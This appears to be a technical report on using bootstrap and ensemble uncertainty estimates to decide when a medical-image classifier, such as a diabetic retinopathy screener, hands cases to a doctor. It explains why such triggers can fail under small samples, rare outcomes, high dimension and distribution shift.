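# Bootstrap uncertainty as a trigger for handing AI decisions to people, and how it fails under distribution shift

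## Deferral, epistemic uncertainty and the bootstrap

The bootstrap is a statistical method for estimating how much a result would change if the data behind it had come out differently. It draws new datasets from the existing one and repeats the calculation on each. In machine learning, a developer can train a model many times on resampled copies of its training data and compare the resulting predictions on a new case. Wide disagreement suggests that the training data do not determine the answer, and a deployed system can then hand the case to a person. This rule depends on assumptions about the data that can hold during development but fail in use.

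### A screening system that refers some of its cases

Diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, is a leading cause of blindness among working-age people in rich countries. In automated screening, a neural network estimates the probability of disease from a photograph of the back of the eye. Regulators have cleared several such systems, including IDx-DR and EyeArt (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, *Beyond Accuracy*, 2026).

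In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) used uncertainty to choose which cases a network of this sort should defer. They produced many predictions for each photograph by randomly switching off parts of the network on each pass (dropout, a different technique from the bootstrap), and took the standard deviation of those predictions as the uncertainty. For one eye, the mean disease probability was 0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.14, and the network correctly labelled it healthy. For another, the mean was 0.68 with a standard deviation of 0.27, and the network wrongly labelled it diseased. The researchers then set aside the 20% of test photographs with the highest uncertainty, as if referring them to a doctor. The network was right on at least 90% of the rest, compared with about 87% when a random 20% was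 set aside. No doctor read the set-aside photographs, so these figures measure only the network's accuracy on the ones it kept.

A rule of this kind, which sends a case to a person when a score passes a threshold, is called a deferral trigger. If u(x) is the score for photograph x and t is the threshold, the system defers when u(x) > t. The model decides the other cases alone. These are the accepted cases, and coverage is their share of all cases. In the experiment above, coverage was 80% and the error rate among accepted cases was at most 10%. Raising t increases coverage, but normally also leads to more errors among the accepted cases. Statisticians also use "coverage" for how often a confidence interval contains the truth, which this report calls "interval coverage".

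According to *RetinaGuard* (Sulman, Saeed and colleagues, 2026), the trigger in a screening programme should refer most of the cases the model gets wrong, keep the error rate among accepted cases under control, and maintain that control when the camera changes or a photograph is degraded. Much of the trouble will turn out to come from the camera.

The error rate among accepted cases can also mislead when disease is rare. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) tests deferral on 101,442 eye photographs, of which only about 3% show glaucoma. A model that declared every eye healthy would be right about 97% of the time but miss every case of glaucoma. The study therefore scores the photographs that the system does not defer by balanced accuracy, which gives the diseased and healthy groups equal weight, and also reports the fraction of diseased eyes that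 the system defers.

### Two reasons to be unsure

Even if a coin is known to be fair, the outcome of the next toss is uncertain. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the outcome and remains even if the true probabilities are known. If a coin of unknown bias is tossed three times and lands heads, heads, tails, the obvious estimate for the probability of heads is 2/3, but three tosses hardly rule out 1/2 or 0.9. Uncertainty about the coin's bias is epistemic, meaning that more data or a better model could reduce it.

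More tosses reduce only the uncertainty about the coin's bias, and each additional toss reduces it by less. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the error in such an estimate shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of tosses. Going from 10 tosses to 1,000 cuts the error by a factor of 10, but another 1,000 tosses cut it by a factor of only 1.41.

A single predicted probability does not distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin known to be fair with a coin about which nothing is known, so that its chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The predicted probability of heads is one half for both coins, because the average of those possible values is one half. A network that outputs 0.5 for a photograph of an eye could be in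 either position. The photograph might show a faint early sign that appears in both healthy and diseased eyes, or a rare lesion with only three examples in the training set. Telling these cases apart requires more information than the probability, and disagreement among several plausible models may provide it.

A doctor may be worth calling in both situations, though for different reasons. An ophthalmologist may have seen hundreds of eyes with the rare lesion. Her diagnosis can also be added to the training set as a labelled example in the region where more data reduce epistemic uncertainty, as Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) argue in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*.

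A thousand more photographs of the same sort would not help with the faint early sign. But the doctor can examine the patient, ask about symptoms or order a better test, and Bhatt and colleagues give a more reliable clinical test as their example of how to reduce aleatoric uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be irreducible, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman treat the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as relative to the information the model has. In their illustration, two classes overlap on one measurement but separate completely once a second is available. If the doctor gets only the same photograph, deferring an ambiguous case may gain very little.

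For classifiers that can decline to answer, *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where the right label is unclear, from novelty rejection, where there was little or no training data. A score that measures only epistemic uncertainty need not flag the ambiguous cases, even if half the model's decisions on them are wrong.

### Efron's procedure

The statistician Bradley Efron introduced the bootstrap in *Bootstrap Methods* (1979). His problem was that an estimate computed from a random sample would have come out differently on another sample, and one would like to know by how much. With unlimited money, one could collect a thousand fresh samples and watch the estimate move. Usually there is only one sample. The procedure makes do with it:

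1. Take the n observations and compute the estimate of interest, such as a mean, a median or a fitted model.
2. Form the empirical distribution, which puts probability 1/n on each observation.
3. Draw n items from that distribution. In practice this means picking from the original observations with replacement, so that some turn up twice or more and others not at all.
4. Recompute the estimate on the new dataset.
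5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 B times and read off how much the B estimates differ, for instance by taking their standard deviation.

With only three tosses, the bootstrap can be done by hand. If heads is 1 and tails is 0, the data are 1, 1, 0 and the estimate is 2/3. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely ways to draw three items with replacement. Eight of them give an estimate of 1, twelve give 2/3, six give 1/3 and one gives 0, so the standard deviation of the estimates is about 0.27. This matches the general formula in Efron's simplest example, where the bootstrap variance for zero-one data with mean x̄ is x̄(1 − x̄)/n. Here the variance is 2/27, whose square root is about 0.27. With 200 heads in 300 tosses, the estimate would still be 2/3, but the standard deviation would fall to 0.027.

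For most estimates no such formula exists, and the computer has to do the B repetitions. Efron estimated that this takes about B times as much computation as the original calculation, and that a thousand repetitions on a small classification problem would cost $4.00 on Stanford's machine. The textbook chapter *The Bootstrap* gives about 300 repetitions as customary for estimating a variance. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, prefers 1,000 for rough work and 10,000 where accuracy matters. These numbers are practical for a mean, which a computer calculates almost instantly, but less practical for a neural network that takes days to train.

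In a deferral trigger, the estimate is the model's prediction on one input. Each resampled dataset yields one fitted model, called a replicate, and the bootstrap spread is how much the replicates' predictions differ on that input. Suppose four replicates give one photograph disease probabilities of 0.08, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.09, and give another 0.05, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.85. The prediction for the second photograph depends heavily on which patients were in the training set. Under some conditions, this spread matches that of a Bayesian posterior (the probability distribution over a model's parameters given the data), but Efron's five steps don't require a Bayesian interpretation.

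### The sample in place of the population

The bootstrap rests on the plug-in principle, which Hesterberg describes as substituting an estimate for something unknown. Statisticians often do this with single numbers, for example when they use a sample's standard deviation because they don't know the population's. The bootstrap does it with the whole distribution. It draws repeated samples from the observed sample, although they would ideally come from the population, and assumes that estimates computed from them vary in much the same way.

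Because the bootstrap substitutes the sample for the population, its estimates cluster around the original estimate rather than the true value. The 27 resamples of the coin flips average to 2/3, and would do so even if the coin were fair. The bootstrap can therefore show that an estimate is unstable, but it doesn't improve the estimate or reveal an error that the sample carries into every resample.

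Small samples make this worse. If all three tosses had been heads, every resample would also be all heads, and the spread would be exactly zero. The bootstrap would then indicate complete certainty from only three tosses, and a fair coin lands the same way three times in a row in one out of four attempts. Even when the data do vary, the bootstrap's standard deviation for a mean is too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), according to Hesterberg. That factor is 0.82 for three tosses and close to 1 for thousands. But a training set of 100,000 photographs may contain only three of a given lesion, and for that lesion the relevant sample size is closer to three. Increasing B does not help, since extra repetitions only reduce resampling noise.

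Discussions of the plug-in principle also use the abbreviation "iid", for "independent and identically distributed". Data are iid if each example is drawn separately from the same unchanging distribution.

Step 2 assumes that the observations are identically distributed, which justifies giving each one equal weight. If a hospital changed its grading standard halfway through collecting its labels, the empirical distribution mixes the two standards and describes neither.

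Step 3 assumes independence, since each draw is made without regard to the others. If the dataset holds ten photographs of each eye, those ten carry much less information than ten photographs of different people, but the resampling treats them as ten separate pieces of evidence, so the spread tends to be too small. Hesterberg generally advises resampling the way the original sample was drawn, which here would mean drawing patients with all their photographs. There are versions of the bootstrap for many kinds of dependent data.

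### Two assumptions

A deferral trigger assumes not only that the training examples were iid, but also that the deployed case comes from the same distribution. These two assumptions are easy to confuse because people often casually say "the data are iid" to mean both.

The assumption that training examples are independent and the assumption that deployed cases come from the training distribution can fail separately. Suppose a hospital picks patients at random from its register and takes one photograph of each, so its training examples are close to iid. If it then buys a new camera, the deployed photographs no longer come from the training distribution. Another hospital trains on ten photographs from each of a few hundred patients, then uses the model on new patients from the same population with the same camera. Its deployed cases come from the training distribution, but its training examples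 are not independent. The second hospital can repair its bootstrap by resampling patients, but resampling can't help the first because none of its old photographs came from the new camera.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a coin. From a run of iid tosses, one can estimate the coin's bias and put a confidence interval around it. If someone then replaces the coin, the interval still correctly describes what the tosses showed about the old coin, but it doesn't apply to the new one.

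Distribution shift is any difference between the distributions of the training and deployment data. Three forms are very common. As in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), x is the input, y is the outcome, p is the training distribution and q is whatever has changed.

- **Covariate shift:** the mix of inputs changes while the relation of outcome to input stays the same, so p(x)p(y|x) becomes q(x)p(y|x), as when a model that predicts commuting times from the weather, trained in summer, meets a snowy winter.
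- **Label shift:** the frequency of the classes changes while each class looks the same as before, so p(x|y)p(y) becomes p(x|y)q(y), as when flu season raises the share of coughing patients who have flu.
- **Concept shift:** the relation of outcome to input changes, so p(x)p(y|x) becomes p(x)q(y|x), as when the usual word for a soft drink differs from one part of the United States to another, an example from the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*.

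The replicates are built without the deployed case, which is used only afterwards to compare their predictions. Whether the replicates disagree more on unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on how the fitted models behave away from their training data, and bootstrap theory does not cover that.

### From the variability of an estimate to a decision about one case

Even without any shift, using the bootstrap to trigger deferral requires more of it than Efron did. His 1979 paper applied it to a classifier, but to estimate an error rate. With ten training examples per class, the classifier's error rate on its own training data was too low by 0.062 on average, and the bootstrap estimated the gap at 0.057. That is impressive for so little data and useful to anyone deciding whether to adopt the classifier, but it doesn't show which individual cases the classifier gets wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman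 observe that a patient wants to know how reliable the result is in her particular case.

Predictions can be stable across bootstrap replicates and still be wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into two parts: the gap between the fitted model and the best model of its type, and the gap between that best model and the truth. Resampling varies the data but not the type of model, so the spread reflects only the first gap. For example, if the data are a million points along a curve and the model is a straight line, every replicate will produce nearly the same wrong line.

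The other difficulty is that a useful trigger must rank wrong decisions above right ones, and a score can be a sensible measure of variability without doing that particularly well. Jebeli and colleagues compared several scores on glaucoma photographs by averaging the error rate among accepted cases over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. For one network, disagreement among five separately trained final layers scored 0.106, while a single model's output probability, which needs no extra computation, scored 0.078. These results don't settle how well the bootstrap would do, because the five layers differed only in their random starting points and in how the researchers split the data, with no bootstrap resampling, and results varied across diseases and networks. They are still a reason to check, when training B replicates, that their disagreement finds errors that one model's own probability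 would have missed.

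## When the bootstrap spread matches a Bayesian posterior

When a screening system scores a new photograph, its training data are already fixed. Deferral should depend on how uncertain the disease probability remains given those data, and a Bayesian posterior describes that uncertainty. It treats the data as fixed and the parameter as random. It starts from a prior, which is a distribution over the parameter before any data arrive. Efron's bootstrap instead treats the true parameter as fixed and the data as random.

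The bootstrap spread and the posterior can still give the same numbers. Suppose a scale reads a person's true weight plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 kg. If the true weight is 70 kg, the readings scatter around 70 with a standard deviation of 1. If instead the reading is 70 and the prior is flat, the posterior for the true weight is also centred on 70 with a standard deviation of 1. This match requires the error to be symmetric and to have the same spread whatever the true value is. Many estimates come close to meeting these conditions when the sample is large.

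Some applied work treats the bootstrap distribution as a posterior. *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, on clinical risk models, takes the parameters from each bootstrap refit as a random draw from the posterior. *Statistical inference with exchangeability and martingales* objects to a similar reading of the parametric bootstrap, arguing that it gives a distribution for the estimator rather than for the true value and uses no prior. Hjort (1991), in *Bayesian and Empirical Bayesian Bootstrapping*, agrees that reading a bootstrap histogram as a posterior is formally incorrect, but concludes that it "isn't so incorrect after all". The size of the error depends on the prior, the model and the amount of data.

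### Rubin's random weights

One can describe Efron's resampling as a way of weighting the observations. If observation i turns up C times in a resample of size n, its weight is C/n. About 37% of the observations don't turn up at all and get a weight of zero. Rubin, in *The Bayesian Bootstrap* (1981), replaced these counts with continuous weights:

1. Draw n independent random numbers from an exponential distribution with mean 1.
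2. Divide each by their sum, so that the n weights add up to 1.
3. Recompute the estimate with each observation weighted accordingly.
4. Repeat B times.

Weights produced this way follow a Dirichlet(1, ..., 1) distribution, which is uniform over all sets of n non-negative weights that add up to 1. Every observation gets a positive weight in every replicate.

For the three tosses heads, heads, tails, Rubin's and Efron's estimates both average 2/3, but the standard deviation is 0.24 for Rubin's and 0.27 for Efron's. For n zero-one observations with mean x̄, Rubin's variance is x̄(1 − x̄)/(n + 1) and Efron's is x̄(1 − x̄)/n. With a few hundred observations, the difference is negligible.

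Their interpretations differ more. Rubin's version treats the population distribution as random, and each set of weights is one candidate for it. Hjort describes the Dirichlet process, a standard prior over distributions, in terms of a guess at the distribution and a number a, which is how many observations the guess counts as. After n real observations, the posterior mean combines the guess and the data in the ratio a to n. Rubin's bootstrap is the limit as a goes to zero, where the guess has no influence and the posterior gives probability only to values already in the sample.

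Rubin did not recommend this prior for general use. According to Aitkin's *Applications of the Bayesian Bootstrap in Finite Population Inference*, Rubin asked whether it is reasonable to assume that every possible distinct value has already been observed. He raised the same doubt about Efron's method and warned against using either without considering whether its assumptions are reasonable.

If k of n yes-or-no outcomes are positive, Rubin's version of the bootstrap gives the positives a total weight that follows a Beta(k, n − k) distribution. This matches the posterior under the Haldane prior, whose density is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)) and so is concentrated near 0 and 1. A uniform prior would give Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) instead.

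With a moderate amount of data, these choices hardly matter. Hjort shows that five approaches agree to first order in large samples: an exact Bayesian analysis with a Dirichlet process prior, his bootstrap approximation to it, Rubin's bootstrap, Efron's bootstrap, and the classical formulas based on the normal distribution. They agree on centre and width but less well on shape, since the exact posterior for the population distribution is about twice as skewed as his approximation.

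Lopes, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification*, applied both methods to 50 draws from a skewed distribution and found a standard deviation for the median of 0.138 with Efron's bootstrap and 0.141 with Rubin's. Both methods also produced intervals that missed the true mean too often. Over 1,000 simulated datasets of 20 observations each, nominal 95% intervals contained it 88.7% of the time with Efron's method and 87.8% with Rubin's.

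### Putting in a model and a prior

A classifier has parameters, and Rubin's weights can be used to refit them. This is the weighted likelihood bootstrap, which Newton and Raftery introduced in *Approximate Bayesian Inference with the Weighted Likelihood Bootstrap* (1994). Ordinary maximum likelihood picks the parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable, by maximising the sum of log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) over the training examples. The weighted version maximises

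Σ wᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

with a fresh set of random weights for each replicate. For a neural network, this means multiplying each training example's loss by its weight and then training as usual. The random quantity is now the model's parameter vector θ. In his thesis, Newton contrasts this with simulating data that might have been observed: the weighted likelihood bootstrap simulates parameters of distributions that might have generated the data actually seen.

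The user does not specify a prior. Newton and Raftery show that the result is correct to first order under quite general conditions, because in large samples the data outweigh any reasonable prior. In small samples the method still implies a prior, which for a single unknown probability with uniform Dirichlet weights is again the Haldane prior.

There are two ways to use a different prior. Newton, Polson and Xu (2020) extended the method to models with a penalty on their parameters, such as the weight decay often used in training neural networks. A penalty on large parameters acts like a prior that favours small ones, and the extended method multiplies the penalty by a random weight too. Newton and Raftery's correction is importance resampling, which weights each replicate by how well it fits the desired posterior and then redraws replicates in proportion to those weights.

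The method's simplicity has another drawback besides the lack of a stated prior. In the published *Discussion of the Paper by Newton and Raftery* (1994), the statistician A. P. Grieve pointed out that for the mean of many standard distributions, the method simulates from the same distribution whichever model the user has in mind. That distribution has variance (n − 1)/(n + 1) × S²/n, where S² is the sample variance. Suppose an instrument has a known measurement error and all its readings are identical. The posterior for the true value should still reflect the known error, but the bootstrap spread is zero because S² is zero.

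Efron (2012), in *Bayesian Inference and the Parametric Bootstrap*, made the choice of prior explicit. The parametric bootstrap simulates new datasets from the fitted model instead of resampling the old one. If θ̂ is the original estimate, each replicate is an estimate θ from one simulated dataset. Efron then weights each replicate by

π(θ) × f(θ̂ given θ) / f(θ given θ̂)

where π is the chosen prior. The numerator of the fraction is the density of the estimate actually obtained if θ were the truth, and the denominator is the density with which the simulation produces θ. Dividing by the denominator corrects for regions where the replicates are crowded or sparse. What the method treats as random is at first the simulated data, and after reweighting the parameter. In the example of the scale, with its symmetric error of constant size, the fraction equals 1. With a flat prior, the unweighted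 bootstrap is then already the posterior.

Efron's example uses 22 students' scores on two tests, which have a correlation of 0.498. He drew 10,000 bootstrap replicates and used the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice meant to add little information. Reweighting the replicates to match the posterior moved the average correlation from 0.490 to 0.473, about a tenth of a standard deviation. The reweighted 95% interval ran from 0.095 to 0.748, close to the exact confidence interval of 0.093 to 0.741. So even with 22 observations, the unweighted bootstrap approximated this posterior well.

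Weights of this kind can become unstable, particularly with many parameters, because a few replicates may get nearly all the weight. In a 2011 R-bloggers post responding to Efron's paper, Christian Robert warned that the variance of the weights may be infinite. Lopes and colleagues' comparison includes a version of Newton and Raftery's method that weights each replicate by the ratio of its likelihood on the original data to its likelihood on its own resample. This ratio varies more widely as the dataset grows, and the coverage of the method's 95% intervals for the mean fell from 70.7% with 20 observations to 10.7% with 1,000. For a network with millions of parameters, unweighted replicates are the realistic option, and they need large samples to match a posterior.

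### Mutual information and the equivalence theorem

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, proved such a match for a score that a deferral trigger can use directly. Their score is the mutual information between the outcome and the model's parameters, which is how much knowing the parameters would reduce uncertainty about the outcome on average. With entropy H as the measure of uncertainty, it is

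mutual information = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction).

For two classes, H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), measured in nats. It is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.69 when p is 0.5. The Bayesian version takes both averages over the posterior, and the bootstrap version takes them over the replicates.

If every replicate gives a photograph a probability of 0.5, the average prediction has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and so does each separate prediction. The mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate ones, is therefore zero, as it should be for purely aleatoric uncertainty. It is 0.0007 nats for four replicates that predict 0.08, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.09, and rises to 0.21 nats when the four predict 0.05, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.85.

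Jain and Bates relate this score to the variance of the predictions. They expand the entropy of each prediction around the average prediction. The first-order terms cancel on averaging, because deviations above and below the mean balance. The second-order terms leave the variance of each class probability, divided by twice that probability. With two classes, the sum simplifies to

mutual information ≈ variance of the prediction / (2p(1 − p)).

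For the four widely spread replicates, the approximation gives 0.18, while the exact value is 0.21. The approximation improves as the replicates get closer together. The mutual information shrinks like 1/n because the variance does.

Because of the denominator, the same variance counts for more when the outcome is nearly certain. A standard deviation of 0.05 contributes 0.005 nats at p = 0.5 but 0.026 at p = 0.05. Jain and Bates find this sensible because more data should remove most of the uncertainty when the model's predictions vary but the true outcome is almost determined.

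Jain and Bates's main theorem is that, for any given input, the ratio of the Bayesian to the bootstrap mutual information tends to 1 as the training set grows, with either Rubin's weights or Efron's counts. The proof combines two older results. In large samples, the posterior for the parameters is approximately normal, with a covariance set by how precisely the data determine the parameters, and the bootstrap distribution of the refitted parameters is approximately normal with the same covariance. Equal covariances give equal prediction variances and, by the expansion, equal mutual information to first order. In a simulated logistic regression, Jain and Bates compared 100 bootstrap refits with 100 draws from the exact posterior, and the two sets of curves looked nearly identical.

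The theorem needs several conditions:

- The training examples are iid.
- The model is correctly specified, so that some setting of its parameters gives the true probability for every input.
- The parameters are identifiable, meaning that enough data would single out the true setting.
- The sample is large, and the number of parameters stays fixed as it grows.
- The prior gives positive density to the region around the true parameters, and the predictions vary smoothly with the parameters and stay strictly between 0 and 1.
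- Training comes very close to the best fit on each reweighted dataset.

Most of these conditions are hard to meet with neural networks. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the predictions, so the data cannot determine a unique setting. Jain and Bates acknowledge that correct specification and identifiability are doubtful for such models. Training also reaches a different solution for each random seed, and in their experiments this variation contributed more to the score than resampling did. If the model is of the wrong type, a posterior within that model misses the resulting bias, as the bootstrap does.

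### Six positives in twenty, and none

A small example shows the bootstrap spread matching a Bayesian posterior, and one way the match can fail. Suppose 20 training photographs of eyes show a certain kind of spot, and 6 of those eyes are diseased. The model predicts the observed disease rate, 0.30, for any new photograph with such a spot.

For 6 successes in 20 trials, the bootstrap standard deviation of the success rate is √(0.3 × 0.7/20) = 0.102. Rubin's Bayesian bootstrap gives 0.100. With a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(7, 15), whose standard deviation is 0.097. These differences are too small to matter for deferral.

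The expansion gives a bootstrap mutual information of 0.0105/(2 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.025 nats, and the exact figure is 0.026. The factor p(1 − p) in the variance cancels with the one in the denominator, leaving 1/(2n). For a model that estimates a separate rate for each group, the score therefore depends almost entirely on how many examples the group has, which is close to what epistemic uncertainty is supposed to mean.

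Now suppose that none of the 20 eyes is diseased. Every replicate then predicts 0, so the spread is zero, as it was for three heads in three tosses. The mutual information is also zero. A uniform prior gives a Beta(1, 21) posterior, with a standard deviation of 0.043 and a 95% upper limit of 13% for the disease rate. If the true rate were 10%, about one in eight samples of 20 eyes would contain no diseased eye.

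| Diseased eyes among 20 | Bootstrap standard deviation | Posterior standard deviation | Bootstrap mutual information (nats) | Posterior mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.102 | 0.097 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.043 | 0 | 0.019 |

The two groups have almost the same epistemic uncertainty under the posterior, since each has 20 examples. But the bootstrap gives the group with no diseased eyes the lowest possible score, so a deferral trigger would never fire for a photograph from that group, however low the threshold.

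Dirichlet weights do not help, because any weighted average of twenty zeros is zero. Efron's reweighting does not help either. A model fitted to these data simulates only healthy eyes, so every replicate equals 0 and no choice of weights can produce a posterior that extends to 13%. The cause is the prior that Rubin questioned, under which outcome values that are not in the data have zero posterior probability, as the textbook chapter *Bayesian bootstrap regression* notes.

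The theorem still holds, but 20 is a small sample for an event this rare. Whether a sample is large enough depends on the expected number of positives. If 1% of eyes with the spot are diseased, a group of 20 contains no diseased eye 82% of the time, and a group of 300 contains none about 5% of the time. A logistic regression or a neural network shares information between groups, so its replicates will not all predict exactly 0. But if the group contains no diseased eye, any spread in their predictions comes from how the model extends patterns it learned from other groups.

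Hjort's version of the bootstrap can repair this by keeping the prior guess instead of letting its weight go to zero. For example, the guess could be a fair coin worth two observations, which for a single rate is the same as the uniform prior. Each replicate then consists of 22 draws, each coming from the 20 real eyes with probability 20/22 and from the coin with probability 2/22. For the group with no diseased eyes, the standard deviation becomes 0.044, close to the posterior's 0.043. This is easy for a single rate, but for photographs someone would have to supply plausible imaginary examples of a disease missing from the training set, which requires knowing roughly what is missing.

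### Other failures with iid data

The bootstrap can also fail when the dataset is large and contains every kind of case. Lopes and colleagues list estimates that do not vary smoothly with the data, heavy-tailed distributions, and models with many parameters as possible causes. The standard example of a non-smooth estimate is the largest value in a sample. About 63% of resamples contain the largest observation and so give exactly the same estimate, however large the sample is. The maximum of a fresh sample from a continuous distribution would practically never equal the old one.

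Some classifiers have the same problem. Suppose a model gives each new photograph of an eye the label of the most similar training photograph, and 30% of eyes resembling the new one are diseased. With fresh training sets, the model would predict disease about 30% of the time. But in about a quarter of training sets, the four most similar photographs all show healthy eyes. A resample leaves out all four only 2% of the time, so at least 98% of the replicates predict a healthy eye. The spread is then close to zero, although the prediction depends largely on which photographs happened to be in the training set. More training data would not change these percentages.

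The usual remedy is the m-out-of-n bootstrap, which draws only m items for each replicate, where m is large but a small fraction of n. If m is n/20, the most similar photograph in a resample is on average about the twentieth most similar in the full training set. Together, the replicates then use the labels of dozens of different photographs, and roughly 30% of replicates predict disease. For an ordinary average, the smaller resamples inflate the spread by a factor of √(n/m), so the user has to scale it back down.

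When a model has many parameters relative to its training examples, the bootstrap can either overstate or understate uncertainty. In *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, El Karoui and Purdom (2015) studied linear regression where the number of parameters, p, is smaller than the number of examples, n, but not negligible beside it. Their simulations used 500 examples under otherwise ideal conditions, with iid data and a correct model. They tested the 95% confidence intervals that two common forms of the bootstrap gave for a single coefficient.

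The pairs bootstrap, which a deferral trigger would normally use, resamples whole examples, input and outcome together, and overestimates the variance. For least squares, El Karoui and Purdom calculate that the bootstrap variance is 1.2 times the true value when p/n is 0.3 and 3 times when p/n is 0.5. At 0.5, the intervals were about 80% wider than they should have been, and they almost never missed the true coefficient, when they should have missed it 5% of the time. Part of the reason is that a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. A model that originally had two examples per parameter is refitted with only about 1.3 distinct examples per parameter, which makes the refits less stable. Once p/n exceeds 0.63, a large resample almost always has fewer distinct examples than parameters, so least squares no longer has a unique solution.

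The residual bootstrap keeps the inputs fixed and creates new outcomes by adding resampled residuals, the gaps between observed and fitted values, to the model's predictions. It underestimates the variance because a model with many parameters fits its training data too closely. With p parameters and n observations, this shrinks the average squared residual by a factor of 1 − p/n. The intervals missed the true coefficient 10% to 15% of the time when p/n was 0.3 and about 20% of the time when it was 0.5. For least squares, a standard rescaling of the residuals corrected the underestimate.

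El Karoui and Purdom also found less variable weights that correct the pairs bootstrap, but these weights depend on the distribution of the inputs and must be set precisely. At p/n = 0.5, the right setting of their adjustment was 0.92, and a setting of 0.95 made the variance about 30% too large.

When the trigger has a fixed threshold, the pairs bootstrap's error causes too many deferrals, which wastes a doctor's time but is safer than too few. With a neural network, we can't count on the bootstrap erring in this safer direction. One network in Jain and Bates's experiments had 14.5 million parameters and 120,000 training examples. That is far outside the range El Karoui and Purdom studied, so we can't predict from their results whether its spread would be too wide or too narrow.

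## Producing the resampled models

Theory gives little guidance on how wide the bootstrap spread of a large network will be, so the developer's choices in producing the replicates matter a lot. These choices are what to resample, how to weight it, whether to also change the random seed, and how many replicates to train.

### What to resample

For a classifier, the developer normally resamples whole training examples, keeping each photograph with its label. For each replicate, the developer should then rerun every later step that uses the training data. If the developer used the data to decide when to stop training, for example, reusing that stopping point for every replicate leaves the uncertainty in that decision out of the spread.

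The spread also leaves out uncertainty about anything the replicates share. Many medical image classifiers reuse a network pretrained on everyday photographs and replace only its final layers. If all replicates use the same pretrained network, it extracts the same features from a given image in each of them, so the choice of features adds nothing to the spread.

One can instead keep the inputs and simulate new outcomes from the fitted model, as in the parametric bootstrap. This suits regression, where a model can predict a mean and a variance for each input. It is less promising for classification, because a large network often fits its training labels almost perfectly. Labels simulated from its predicted probabilities would then nearly always match the original ones, so the replicates would hardly differ.

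### Why a resample weakens a neural network

The chance that one draw from n photographs misses a given photograph is 1 − 1/n. The n draws are independent, so the chance that they all miss it is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 1/e, or about 0.368, as n grows. A resample therefore includes about 63% of the photographs: about 37% appear once, 18% twice and 8% three times or more.

The bootstrap depends on some of this loss. If only three training photographs show a rare lesion, about 5% of resamples contain none of them, and the resulting disagreement between models reflects how few examples there are. But each resample also omits about 37% of the other photographs. The extra copies of the remaining photographs make up for little of this loss, because training already uses each photograph many times.

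Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed avoiding the loss with a deep ensemble, which is several networks trained on the same data with different random seeds. They argue that resampling is a good way to make models differ when training always ends at the same solution, as in logistic regression. A neural network has many possible solutions, and randomness in the starting point and the order of the examples already leads training runs to different ones. In their experiments, bagging (averaging models trained on bootstrap resamples) gave worse results than training every network on all the data. Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, also found that bagging reduced predictive performance.

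Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, compared the ordinary bootstrap with a deep ensemble on regression problems. To have known true answers, they fitted a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to each of eight standard datasets and treated its predictions as the truth. They then simulated 100 training sets from each forest. The ordinary bootstrap's errors were larger than the deep ensemble's on all eight datasets, by between 3% and 38%. On the concrete dataset, the root mean squared error was 12.5 for the bootstrap and 10.4 for the deep ensemble.

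The bootstrap's confidence intervals were also worse. An 80% interval should contain the true value in about 80 of the 100 simulations for every input. On the concrete data, actual coverage typically differed from 80% by 57 percentage points for the bootstrap and 29 for the deep ensemble. Bias is a likelier cause than narrow intervals, since the bootstrap's intervals were wider on average. Networks trained on too little data can all miss in the same direction, which puts the interval in the wrong place.

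Sluijterman and colleagues' own method, bootstrapped deep ensembles, measures the effect of limited data without taking any data away:

1. Train five networks on all the data, each with its own seed, and save a copy of each after 70% of the training.
2. For each network, simulate new outcomes from its predicted means and variances.
3. Return to the saved copy and repeat the last 30% of the training with the simulated outcomes.
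4. Estimate the variance due to limited data from how far each network's predictions moved, and the variance due to random seeds from the differences among the five original networks.

A network retrained from a late copy is likely to end near the original solution, so that its predictions change because of the new outcomes rather than the randomness of training. The system still predicts with the five original networks, so it is exactly as accurate as a deep ensemble. On the concrete data, the typical gap in interval coverage fell to 16 percentage points, and the intervals beat the deep ensemble's on seven of the eight datasets. The method requires 30% more training.

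The method works only for regression, but part of its design can be used for classification. One model, or a deep ensemble, trained on all the data can make the predictions, while the replicates are used only to estimate the spread.

### Counts or Dirichlet weights

Rubin's Dirichlet weights give every example a positive weight, and Jain and Bates chose them because this seems to avoid the loss of data. But about 10% of the examples get less than a tenth of the average weight. The effective sample size, commonly measured as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is about n/2 for both Dirichlet weights and Efron's counts.

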